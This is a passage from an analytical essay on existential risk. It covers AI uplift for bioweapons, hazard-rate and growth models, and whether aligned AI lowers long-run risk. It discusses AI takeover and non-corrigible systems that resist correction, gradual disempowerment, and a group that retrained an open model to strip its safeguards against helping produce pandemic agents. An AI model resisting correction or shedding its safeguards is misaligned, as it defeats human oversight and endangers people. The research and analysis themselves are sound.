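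The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The work was also easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. On the other hand, the trial may have understated how much AI would help a determined attacker, since participants had only four hours of training in using it and could not study outside the sessions.

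The models were part of the problem. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND studied the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. More accurate models could remove that barrier, though they would hardly help with a lack of manual skill.

Evidence on stronger models comes largely from their developers. *CB Threat Models* summarises the two thresholds Anthropic uses. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic treats its Mythos 5 model as having CB-1 capabilities. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly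 help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, agrees that this version probably hasn't reached CB-2. But it objects that the finding depends heavily on a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and that Anthropic doesn't report asking any third party to verify it.

These classifications don't contradict the trial, which tested older models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* explains that companies have tightened safeguards because they can no longer rule out that their models could help a beginner. That is a weaker claim than that the models do help. The trial also provides no evidence about trained scientists, who can recognise bad advice. Specialists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have already used AI to design viruses, and they reported that 16 of the designs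 produced viruses that infect and kill bacteria.

### Clancy's yearly rate for engineered disease

Evidence about laboratory skills can't be converted directly into a hazard rate, because the rate also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how far the disease spreads. Clancy instead derives a rate from the 2022 forecasting tournament, in four steps:

1. Estimate when forecasters expect the world to change drastically, using their answers about extinction and about economic growth above 15 percent a year, a possible result of transformative AI.
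2. Adjust the pandemic forecasts upwards to allow for this. A forecaster may give a low chance of an engineered pandemic by 2100 because they expect AI to transform the world first, even if they think the danger is high until then.
3. Fit a curve in which the danger starts low, jumps when the necessary technology arrives, and then stays constant.
4. Convert the chance of a pandemic into chances of death and extinction, using forecasts of how severe such pandemics would be.

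| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| When the danger jumps | About 2038 | About 2037 |
| A person's yearly chance of dying, before the jump | 0.002% | 0.0075% |
| The same chance after the jump | 0.0041% | 0.046% |
| Yearly chance of human extinction after the jump | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |

Over a century, these extinction rates amount to 0.02 percent for the superforecasters and 2.3 percent for the experts. The experts' figure is fairly close to Ord's 1 in 30, but the two groups differ by a factor of more than 100. Both groups made their forecasts before the laboratory trial and the models that followed.

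Clancy assumes a 2 percent chance each year that the period he models will end, and transformative AI accounts for 1.6 points of this. If AI arrives at a rate of 1.6 percent a year and removes the biological danger, the experts' figures imply a 1.4 percent chance that an engineered pandemic causes extinction first, counting from the jump. If nothing ever removed the danger, the chance over a thousand years would be 20 percent.

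Clancy ends the period at transformative AI because past trends would no longer be a useful guide after that point, not because he assumes the world becomes safe. What follows could be explosive growth, disempowerment or extinction. A survival model that uses his rate needs a separate estimate of the biological hazard after the transition.

### How the date of the transition changes exposure

McAleese compares what humanity gains and loses if superintelligence arrives later. He guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, starting from 50 percent in 2022. Meanwhile, the world stays exposed to natural disasters, continuing man-made risks such as nuclear war, and the arrival of other dangerous technologies.

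Natural disasters and continuing man-made risks total about 0.003 percent a year by Ord's figures, so delaying advanced AI by a year removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. If these were the only dangers besides AI, humanity could wait a thousand years with little added risk.

McAleese puts the combined existential risk from new technologies other than AI at about 8 percent this century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. An aligned superintelligence could help humanity survive the arrival of those technologies if it came before them, but not if it came last.

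In the simplest case, delay means facing the whole 8 percent before AI arrives. If q is 50 percent now, the delay is worthwhile only if it brings q below about 46 percent, which takes a little over four years at McAleese's rate. If q is 10 percent now, it has to fall to about 2 percent. McAleese would rather avoid the trade-off by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. That becomes difficult if AI accelerates all of biology, since much of the same knowledge can be used to make both vaccines and weapons.

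His comparison assumes that an aligned superintelligence would eliminate every later risk, which goes further than Shulman's claim that aligned AI would block misaligned AI and many other threats. One commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* doubts that aligned systems could stop hostile ones so reliably, and thinks the risk from hostile systems alone might be 1 to 5 percent per century. According to one reply, aligned systems would already be using the available energy and would vastly outnumber any new hostile ones. Even the commenter's lowest figure is about three times McAleese's total for natural disasters and continuing man-made risks. If that figure is right, AI could remove all of those risks and still leave the world more dangerous.

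### When waiting pays

Binder's test for when to deploy is easier to apply in terms of q, the probability that the transition goes badly. Let b be the yearly hazard from all other causes, and assume for now that a successful transition ends it. Waiting another year lowers the chance of survival by about b(1 − q), because the other hazards make a difference only if the transition would have gone well. It also raises that chance by the amount q falls. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as q falls by more than b(1 − q) a year. With b at 0.1 percent and q at 10 percent, the threshold is 0.09 percentage points a year. Clancy converts Ord's estimate of the risk from everything except AI into 0.08 percent a year, which gives a threshold of 0.07 points.

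If a hazard of b₁ a year remains after the transition, an earlier transition removes only the difference. For survival to any fixed later date, waiting pays while q falls by more than (b − b₁)(1 − q) a year. With q at 10 percent:

| Other hazards before the transition | After it | Waiting pays if, each year, q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0 | falls by more than 0.09 points |
| 0.1% a year | 0.05% a year | falls by more than 0.045 points |
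| 0.1% a year | 0.15% a year | falls, or rises by less than 0.045 points |
| 0.3% a year | 0 | falls by more than 0.27 points |

Evidence that AI helps people build weapons can support either hastening or delaying the transition to advanced AI. If today's models triple the other hazards and a successful transition would end them, humanity has more reason to reach it soon, but it has more reason to wait if the extra danger arrives with the transition and persists afterwards.

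McAleese's guess of one point a year is eleven times the 0.09-point threshold, so he could be too optimistic by a factor of ten and waiting would still be worthwhile. There is little other evidence, and elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, knew of no survey that had asked how the risk from AI varies with its arrival date. It is also possible that q may not fall. McAleese points out that as computer hardware gets cheaper, more organisations will be able to build a superintelligence, including some that can't afford a safety team. If that outweighed the progress in alignment, delay would make the transition more dangerous while the other hazards continued to accumulate.

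## Whether economic and technological growth eventually lowers the hazard

The calculations so far treat the hazard from causes other than AI as something humanity can only wait out or escape. Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to explain where it comes from. In their models, the hazard depends on the state of technology and on how much people give up for safety, and progress can eventually lower it. The December 2025 version of their paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and may easily be high. If AI speeds up growth, this result could be a reason to welcome it, but AI may not meet the conditions the result depends on.

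### Less time at each level of technology

In the simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. Write δ(A) for the yearly hazard at that level and Ȧ for the speed at which technology advances. Humanity then spends 1/Ȧ years on each unit of progress, so the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

taken over every level from today's upwards. Doubling the speed through any stretch halves the hazard humanity collects there. If a dangerous stretch carries 0.2 percent a year and takes 50 years to cross, it adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard, a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. Crossing it in 25 years brings that down to 4.9 percent. People living through a faster crossing might still think speed was making things worse, because they would see the hazard rate climb sooner.

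A temporary burst of progress improves humanity's long-run chances only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe enough for the total hazard over all time to be finite. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any normal pace of progress. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make an infinite total finite, while permanent stagnation makes the total infinite by fixing the hazard rate at a positive level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might fall, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

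A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, an online discussion, objects that stagnation might be better if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high. Suppose stagnation carries a 0.01 percent risk each year, while growth carries a single 50 percent risk followed by complete safety. Stagnation then gives humanity better odds of surviving to any date in the next 6,900 years, and growth gives better odds after that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare only the chances of surviving indefinitely, so their conclusion against stagnation depends on either a long horizon or a present hazard that is already substantial.

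### A case in which faster progress is fatal

The formula also assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. In a counterexample from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard rate is A(t) × (1 + t)^(−2), where the second factor represents policies and safety tools that improve at the same pace however fast technology advances.

If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−1.5). The total area under the hazard curve is 2, so the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−2), about 13.5 percent. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−0.5). This rate still falls towards zero, but the area up to time t is 2√(1 + t) − 2, which grows without limit, so the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

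The same two speeds give the opposite result if the hazard depends on technology alone and is equal to 1/A:

| Hazard rate | Slower progress, A = (1 + t)^0.5 | Faster progress, A = (1 + t)^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/A: safety comes with technology | Cumulative hazard infinite, survival 0 | Cumulative hazard 2, survival 13.5% |
| A × (1 + t)^(−2): safety comes with time | Cumulative hazard 2, survival 13.5% | Cumulative hazard infinite, survival 0 |

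Much of the disagreement about the pace of AI seems to be about which row is more accurate. Amodei's argument for working one or two more years on current models belongs in the second row, because it assumes that understanding takes time that faster development would not provide. Progress on laws and treaties also depends largely on calendar time. But if AI systems come to do most of the safety research, safety will advance with technology and the first row will be more accurate.

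Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result concerns speeding up all technology at once. They accept that bringing forward vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more for safety than changing the speed of everything. A company that advances AI capabilities speeds up one technology, and possibly not the ones that would make it safe.

### Why a richer society might buy more safety

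Nothing in the simplest model explains why advanced technology should become safe, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add policy. Society could consume everything its technology makes possible, A, but chooses to consume only a fraction x of it. The rest goes on protection such as disease monitoring, or is the income people lose by banning a dangerous process. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale. The exponent α is positive, so technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. The exponent β measures how well sacrifices work. At β = 2, giving up a tenth of potential consumption cuts the hazard by 19 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is above 1, which means that safety spending has diminishing returns, and that β is greater than α. The second assumption matters more. Substituting x = C/A, where C is actual consumption,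 gives

δ = δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β

If β exceeds α, the hazard would fall in a society that held its consumption constant and put all further growth into safety. If β does not exceed α, the hazard can fall only if people become poorer, and lasting survival would require consumption to shrink towards zero.

How much a society will give up depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1.5, doubling consumption makes a further dollar worth about a third as much. The best policy balances the cost of a small percentage cut in consumption against the protection it buys:

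C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

The left side is the cost. On the right, v is the value the planner places on humanity's future, so δ × v is what the current hazard threatens to destroy each year. In a poor society, even the first sacrifice costs more than it is worth. People consume everything they can, x stays at 1, and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, the two sides balance, and the hazard is

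δ = C^(1−γ) / (βv)

If γ is above 1, the numerator shrinks as consumption grows, while v levels off because each additional year of riches adds little to it. The hazard then falls exponentially, and humanity has a positive chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to give humanity that chance. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic estimates that put γ above 1.

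The resulting rise and fall in risk is called a Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk in a 2019 draft. The curve can appear even if the planner cares little about distant generations, because even someone who discounts the future heavily will spend more on safety when extra consumption adds little to their welfare.

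In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, which starts in 1949, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the hazard reaches about 0.1 percent a year today, to match Stern's figure. The hazard peaks near 0.18 percent around 2050 and later declines by about 0.4 percent a year. From today, humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. They chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see, so this is not a forecast, but it does show how much people would have to give up for safety. In the long run, the share of potential consumption that people keep falls by 1.2 percent a year, so after a century at that pace they would be giving up about 70 percent of what they could consume. Their consumption would still grow, but by only 0.8 percent a year.

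Slow growth can also undo the result. With the same parameters, if technology grows only as fast as t⁵, society does not get rich quickly enough and the cumulative hazard is infinite. Besides shortening the time spent at each level of technology, faster growth brings forward the years in which people will pay for safety, and the prospect of a better future makes that future worth protecting sooner.

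The gain from a single burst of progress is small, however. If the world jumped ten years ahead today, humanity would skip a decade of hazard at a little over 0.1 percent a year, and its chance of surviving indefinitely would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. An added one-time hazard of 0.011 would cancel this gain, so if AI brought forward a decade of general progress but the rush made the AI transition just 1.1 percentage points more dangerous, the acceleration would be a slight loss.

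### Whether wealth reaches the dangers that matter

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, according to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. He objects that the model he examined, from an early draft by Aschenbrenner, ties existential risk to consumption, while the worst risks plausibly come from technology. A society can limit consumption without reducing the risk from an engineered virus or a hostile AI system.

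Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply briefly that their newer model withstands this criticism. The hazard in that model does rise directly with technology, and x covers bans on dangerous processes as well as ordinary restraint. This answers the objection as Thorstad put it, but a similar doubt applies to the condition β > α, which requires sacrifices to work well enough to outpace every danger that new technology creates, forever. That is plausible for a hazardous factory, which people can close at a known cost, but harder to believe of a pathogen design that anyone can copy or an AI system that can resist being switched off, because spending more would not reduce those hazards much. Even a tiny constant hazard that policy could not reduce would rule out indefinite survival. Aschenbrenner already conceded in his 2019 draft that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size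 of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

In the example, society makes no sacrifices until the hazard peaks, which is plainly wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that small changes to the hazard function would let safety spending begin while risk is still rising, without changing the long-run outcome. That outcome depends on how well the last and most expensive sacrifices work, and nobody has made those yet.

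The other weak point is the assumption of a single planner. Real governments compete, and each may count only the harm to its own citizens. Suppose five equal powers each create a fifth of the hazard and ignore the harm to the other four. For a given level of consumption, the hazard will be about five times what a single planner would choose. With γ at 1.5, consumption would have to be 25 times higher to bring it back down, which takes about 400 years at 0.8 percent growth a year. This rivalry delays the decline in the hazard but doesn't prevent it, though the delay may reduce the chance of survival by more than growth raises it. The calculation also leaves out the military advantage a country might get from the dangerous technology itself, which doesn't obviously shrink as people get richer.

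There is some evidence that efforts to reduce existential risk have grown. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Ord that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. Three centuries earlier, hardly anybody had the concept of a man-made existential catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the $100 million greatly understates the total effort, since it omits the cost of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. But they acknowledge that other researchers have argued that current policy is far from optimal, even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates. They also accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

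### When progress itself is dangerous

All of this concerns state risk. For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, where ζ measures how strongly the danger responds to speed. Without any policy response, the cumulative hazard becomes

H = ∫ δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total hazard, as in Jones's "Russian roulette" model and Gan's model of the AI transition. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles it.

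A good policy response strengthens the case for acceleration. Once society is already sacrificing consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), because faster progress also prompts people to take more precautions. With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, that threshold is 5 rather than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this result exaggerates the benefit, because their formula assumes that one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way at the time. That assumption is fair for wastewater monitoring, which can catch a leak from any laboratory, but not for safety equipment, which each laboratory needs separately.

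State and transition risk can pull in opposite directions. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the December 2025 version explains that this can make the safest growth rate finite, but that it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. To see why, suppose that at today's speed a stretch of technology carries a state hazard of 0.08 and a transition hazard of 0.02, with ζ = 2:

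| Speed, relative to today | State hazard | Transition hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.16 | 0.01 | 15.6% |
| Same | 0.08 | 0.02 | 9.5% |
| Twice | 0.04 | 0.04 | 7.7% |
| Four times | 0.02 | 0.08 | 9.5% |
| Eight times | 0.01 | 0.16 | 15.6% |

The safest speed here is twice today's. If the sizes of the two hazards at today's speed were swapped, the safest speed would be half of today's. A speed close to zero would let the state hazard accumulate almost without limit, so stopping completely would be safest only if there were no state risk.

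2PM concludes from the paper that caution should take the form of steering and reinforcement rather than braking. The mathematics doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because braking lowers the risk when the speed is above the safest one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies. In their second model, growth lowers risk largely because it brings severe regulation sooner.

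AI probably involves both kinds of risk, as in Gan's model. Nuclear weapons and engineered disease add to the state risk, so a permanent halt would prolong humanity's exposure to it. There is good reason to think that ζ is above 1 for AI, because developers who move quickly have less time to learn from one model before they build the next. But nobody has measured ζ, and it needn't be the same at every stage. Speed might add little risk while models are weak and a great deal once they can resist correction. An argument for faster growth in general, based on centuries of state risk, is therefore very weak evidence about the right speed for those few years.

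### Trading growth against AI risk

Jones asks how much existential risk is worth accepting for the growth AI could bring. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, reports his finding that strongly risk-averse people should be very cautious, since even infinite wealth might not justify a chance of extinction. The result depends mostly on γ, which measures risk aversion. Suppose people now consume ten times the level at which life is barely worth living. At γ = 2, even unlimited consumption would make their lives only about 11 percent better, so a planner should accept at most a 10 percent chance of extinction to get it. At γ = 1, the value of consumption has no upper limit, and a hundredfold increase would justify a 67 percent chance of extinction.

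Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. In an example with invented numbers rather than his, a planner with γ = 2 who counted only people already alive would accept a risk of up to 55 percent if AI brought unlimited consumption and doubled lifespans. That figure is the risk people would tolerate, and a larger benefit doesn't make the transition any safer.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a high γ, meaning that utility flattens quickly as consumption rises, leads a rich society to buy safety. A high γ also makes AI-driven wealth less worth taking risks for. These two results are compatible if growth is gradual and people control it, but they conflict if the only way to get rich quickly is to take a large one-time risk.

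In Jones's model that risk comes once. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow it to come later as well. They break the chance of an AI catastrophe into four parts: p₁ that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ that it takes over the main decisions, p₃ that its goals are misaligned from the start, and p₄ that it is not corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct its goals as new facts come to light. The total is

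p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each probability is 50 percent, the total is 19 percent, and a third of that comes from AI that was well aligned at first. In another of their illustrations, AI is certain to arrive, takeover and misalignment each have a 30 percent chance, and non-corrigibility has a 50 percent chance. The total is then 19.5 percent, and more than half of that comes from AI that was well aligned at first. They made these numbers up to match the range of published opinion, since to their knowledge nobody had asked experts for the separate probabilities.

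On the second path, the side effects of growth are one possible cause of catastrophe. An AI system that runs the economy might raise consumption for decades before anyone notices that it is also raising the hazard, through pollution, new weapons or people's loss of purpose. If its goals have become fixed by then, it won't change course. Growiec and Prettner keep the link between consumption and risk from the Kuznets-curve models but remove the safety response. In their milder versions, the hazard rises only with the logarithm of consumption, or levels off below a ceiling. Extinction is still certain eventually, because the hazard never returns to zero.

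Growiec and Prettner expect such an economy to grow at the pace of computing hardware, historically 20 to 30 percent a year, compared with 1.75 percent if people stay in charge. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and each doubling of consumption adds 0.1 percentage points a year:

| Growth in consumption | Chance of catastrophe in 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75% a year | 3% | 12% |
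| 25% a year | 33% | 80% |

In both rows the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero, so by Trammell and Aschenbrenner's measure the faster growth does no harm. But it brings extinction much closer. They note a similar effect in their own model, where acceleration can shorten humanity's expected survival time when γ is below 1.

The cases differ in who decides how much to spend on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume someone keeps adjusting x as the danger changes. Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive growth requires people to give up that decision, because waiting for human approval would slow the economy too much. But people might be able to keep control of a few safety decisions while automating almost everything else. If they can't, they must rely on the AI system to keep choosing as they would. Growiec and Prettner expect a corrigible system to do this, and the hazard would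 then rise and fall much as it does under a human planner.

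## Whether risk falls once AI systems are aligned

Even an AI system that managed danger as well as a careful human planner might leave a small hazard behind, and over long enough periods a small hazard is fatal. At a constant rate, humanity has an even chance of surviving a period if the cumulative hazard over that period is ln 2, or about 0.69. Dividing 0.69 by the number of centuries gives the highest residual hazard that still allows even odds:

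| Time to survive | Highest hazard per century for even odds | Fall needed from Ord's 1 in 6 this century |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.69% | 26-fold |
| 100,000 years | 0.069% | 260-fold |
| 1 million years | 0.007% | 2,600-fold |

The last figure is lower than Ord's estimate of the risk from natural causes alone, which is 0.01 percent a century. At that rate, if aligned AI removed every man-made danger but did nothing about asteroids and volcanoes, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years.

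In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that people who think risk is high now will find it especially hard to justify such a low figure. They think risk is high because new technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself. Future technology will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. To expect risk to fall, they need a reason to think that humanity will soon manage dangerous technology far better than it does today. Aligned AI might be that reason, but Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. His doubts about the time of perils therefore concern other arguments for it.

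### The case that aligned AI ends the time of perils

One of those other arguments is that people will become wiser. Thorstad quotes Bostrom's suggestion that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce risk by the enormous factor required. With unity, for example, a government responsible for 5 percent of the world's people would act for everyone and so have twenty times as much at stake, and for India or China the factor would be less than seven. Even if the hazard fell twentyfold, Ord's 1 in 6 risk would fall only to 0.9 percent a century, which gives humanity an even chance of lasting about 7,600 years.

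AI might achieve more because it could do much of the work itself. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted on the Alignment Forum, gives the most detailed argument that aligned systems would help to align their successors. Suppose that millions of superintelligent systems work on alignment for years, thinking more than 100 times faster than people. Systems aligned well enough to make some progress would build better-aligned ones, which would do better alignment research in turn, while systems too badly aligned to help would make little progress. The notes therefore suggest that a halfway state, in which AI stays slightly misaligned for decades, may be unstable.

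Aligned systems could also defend against other dangers, as Shulman expects. In the version that Thorstad attributes to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single entity controls civilisation and manages its existential risks. Finally, AI could improve decisions. Leaders with truthful, highly capable AI advisers would hear in advance if a policy was heading for disaster. According to the notes, aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than people, and it might be a grave mistake not to hand decisions over to it.

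Some of these premises are supported by arguments. AI systems run fast and are easy to copy, so we can reasonably expect them to do a great deal of alignment research once they are good at it. Leaders who want to keep their power and their lives have an obvious reason to consult advisers who can warn them. Other premises are mostly assumed: that the first systems will be aligned well enough to start the improvement, that people or AI can check whether the research is right, that defence can keep up with attack, and that leaders will act on unwelcome advice. The arguments also support only the view that risk would fall. We can't use them to calculate whether the residual hazard would be 1 percent or 0.007 percent a century, a difference that is decisive for long-run survival.

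### One system, all leading systems, or every later system

"Alignment succeeds" could mean that one AI system does what its developers or users intend, that all the leading systems do, or that every later system will too. Suppose five companies each have a 90 percent chance of aligning their leading system, independently of one another. The chance that all five succeed is about 59 percent. If all five must succeed with each of ten generations of systems, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. These estimates are too low if companies share methods, since they would then tend to succeed or fail together.

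One aligned system could be enough if it were able to stop all the others. This is why Bostrom's single entity is attractive, though anyone who controlled it could use it to seize power. Without such dominance, safety depends on the least aligned system that can do serious harm. Aligning all the leading systems works only until cheaper hardware lets less careful developers build something equally capable. The residual hazard can stay low permanently only if alignment holds for every later system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, or if defences work against the systems where it fails.

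Even that wouldn't settle the matter, because an AI system can do exactly what its user intends when the user intends something terrible.

### Aligned systems with destructive users

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent system to design and help release a virus that would kill most of humanity. Developers train their systems to refuse such requests, so in practice alignment also means enforcing limits on users. Nielsen doubts that the limits will last. Armed forces are unlikely to accept a system that withholds dangerous knowledge, and some open-source developers won't accept one either. Retraining can also remove the limits. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model, which made it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

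Nielsen expects unrestricted AI systems to remain easier to build than restricted ones. Understanding how the world works is a clear goal, and developers can test against reality whether they have reached it. Restricting a system also requires deciding which knowledge is too dangerous to share, and different groups will disagree about this because it is a matter of opinion.

Very few people want to end the world, but some have tried. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders set out to bring about an apocalypse. According to a historian quoted by Nielsen, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI would give such groups the competence they have lacked. The case also gives some support to the opposite view, since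 a rich and unusually skilled group tried several times and fell far short of its goal.

Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply relies on institutions rather than on AI systems refusing to help. Governments can control the equipment for making viruses, companies can screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and police and intelligence agencies can look for people planning attacks, all with help from advanced AI. Nielsen agrees that this will work well in the short term, as it has for thousands of earlier inventions. He is much less confident about the longer term, because AI could make individuals more capable faster than institutions can adapt. The risk would then depend heavily on how destructive the easiest weapons to make turn out to be.

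### Technologies that could let a few people destroy civilisation

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such weapons exist and that research will eventually uncover them. Nielsen calls them "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap, easily made technologies that could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of it. Nobody knows of one yet, but he mentions mirror bacteria as a candidate. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria, and some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Simple nuclear bombs are another worry. The nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor said he knew a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. Builders would still need fissile material, which governments control fairly well.

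Researchers may not anticipate such a discovery. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly believed one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would be inert.

In a survival model, finding a recipe for ruin resembles a transition risk, but the danger doesn't end there. Once the knowledge has spread, somebody could use it in any later year, so it adds a state risk too. Suppose a million people are able to use the recipe and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. That makes about one attempt a year, and the hazard depends on how many attempts get past the defences:

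| Attempts that defences stop | Hazard per year | Humanity has even odds of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 69 years |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 690 years |
| 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 690,000 years |

Humanity would have even odds of lasting a million years only if no more than one attempt in 1.4 million succeeded. Catching attackers one at a time is unlikely to be that reliable. Defences that make the weapon useless could do better. Nielsen compares this approach to fire safety, on which the United States spent more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. That money went on measures such as safer materials and early detection, not on trying to make matches that can't burn houses down. For biology, he mentions making ordinary buildings much harder for a disease to spread through. He notes that high-containment laboratory space costs only a small multiple of the price of San Francisco property, so rich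 countries could probably afford a milder version if they were frightened enough.

An aligned system might also foresee that a line of research would lead to a recipe for ruin and stop before reaching it. Many scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria did something similar when they explained the dangers in the journal *Science* and publicly abandoned the work. But such restraint protects humanity only if everyone able to finish the research holds back, including anyone whose AI system has no such limits. The hypothesis may also be false, or true only to a degree, and Nielsen now prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is. In 1900 the great powers could not have caused human extinction, but by 1960 they could plausibly threaten it by spending a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering is now putting world-changing destruction within reach of smaller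 groups.

Nielsen concludes from this that alignment is the wrong main goal, a view many alignment researchers reject. He thinks the main concern should be how much destructive power AI adds to the world, whether people or AI systems use it. He also thinks that alignment research speeds up AI development by making AI easier to sell. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass-market product, and the product's success helped set off the race towards superintelligence. Nielsen fears that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction more likely, but he desperately hopes he is wrong.

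Nielsen's argument gives strong reason to think that alignment isn't enough, but his claim that alignment work raises the total risk needs more support. Bringing dangers forward makes a catastrophe more likely only if defences fail to speed up as well. He expects defences to lag because they often need coordination across society, which is limited by how fast institutions act. That may be right, but he also has to show that AI companies would have gone much more slowly without alignment methods, and that the benefit of the delay would have outweighed the danger of less controllable systems. He raises the historical objection that people in 5000 BCE would have expected widespread destruction if they had imagined everyone having a thousand times as much destructive power, yet laws and institutions improved instead. He considers it foolish to assume that they will improve fast enough again.

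### Losing influence while every system does as asked

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without weapons, malicious users or any coordinated attempt by AI systems to take control. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems can't function without human work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy.

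If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, much of this influence could disappear. Companies that keep people in charge would lose business to companies that don't. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent citizens whose work it no longer needed. Each loss would make the others harder to resist, because companies that gained from replacing people could spend some of their profits on changing laws and public opinion. People might stay prosperous while controlling less and less of the economy. In a harsher outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to meet basic needs.

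Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, says in a podcast that Wilbin summarises that ordinary competition still creates a race to the bottom even if your personal AI assistant is perfectly aligned with you. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome if developers solve alignment and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

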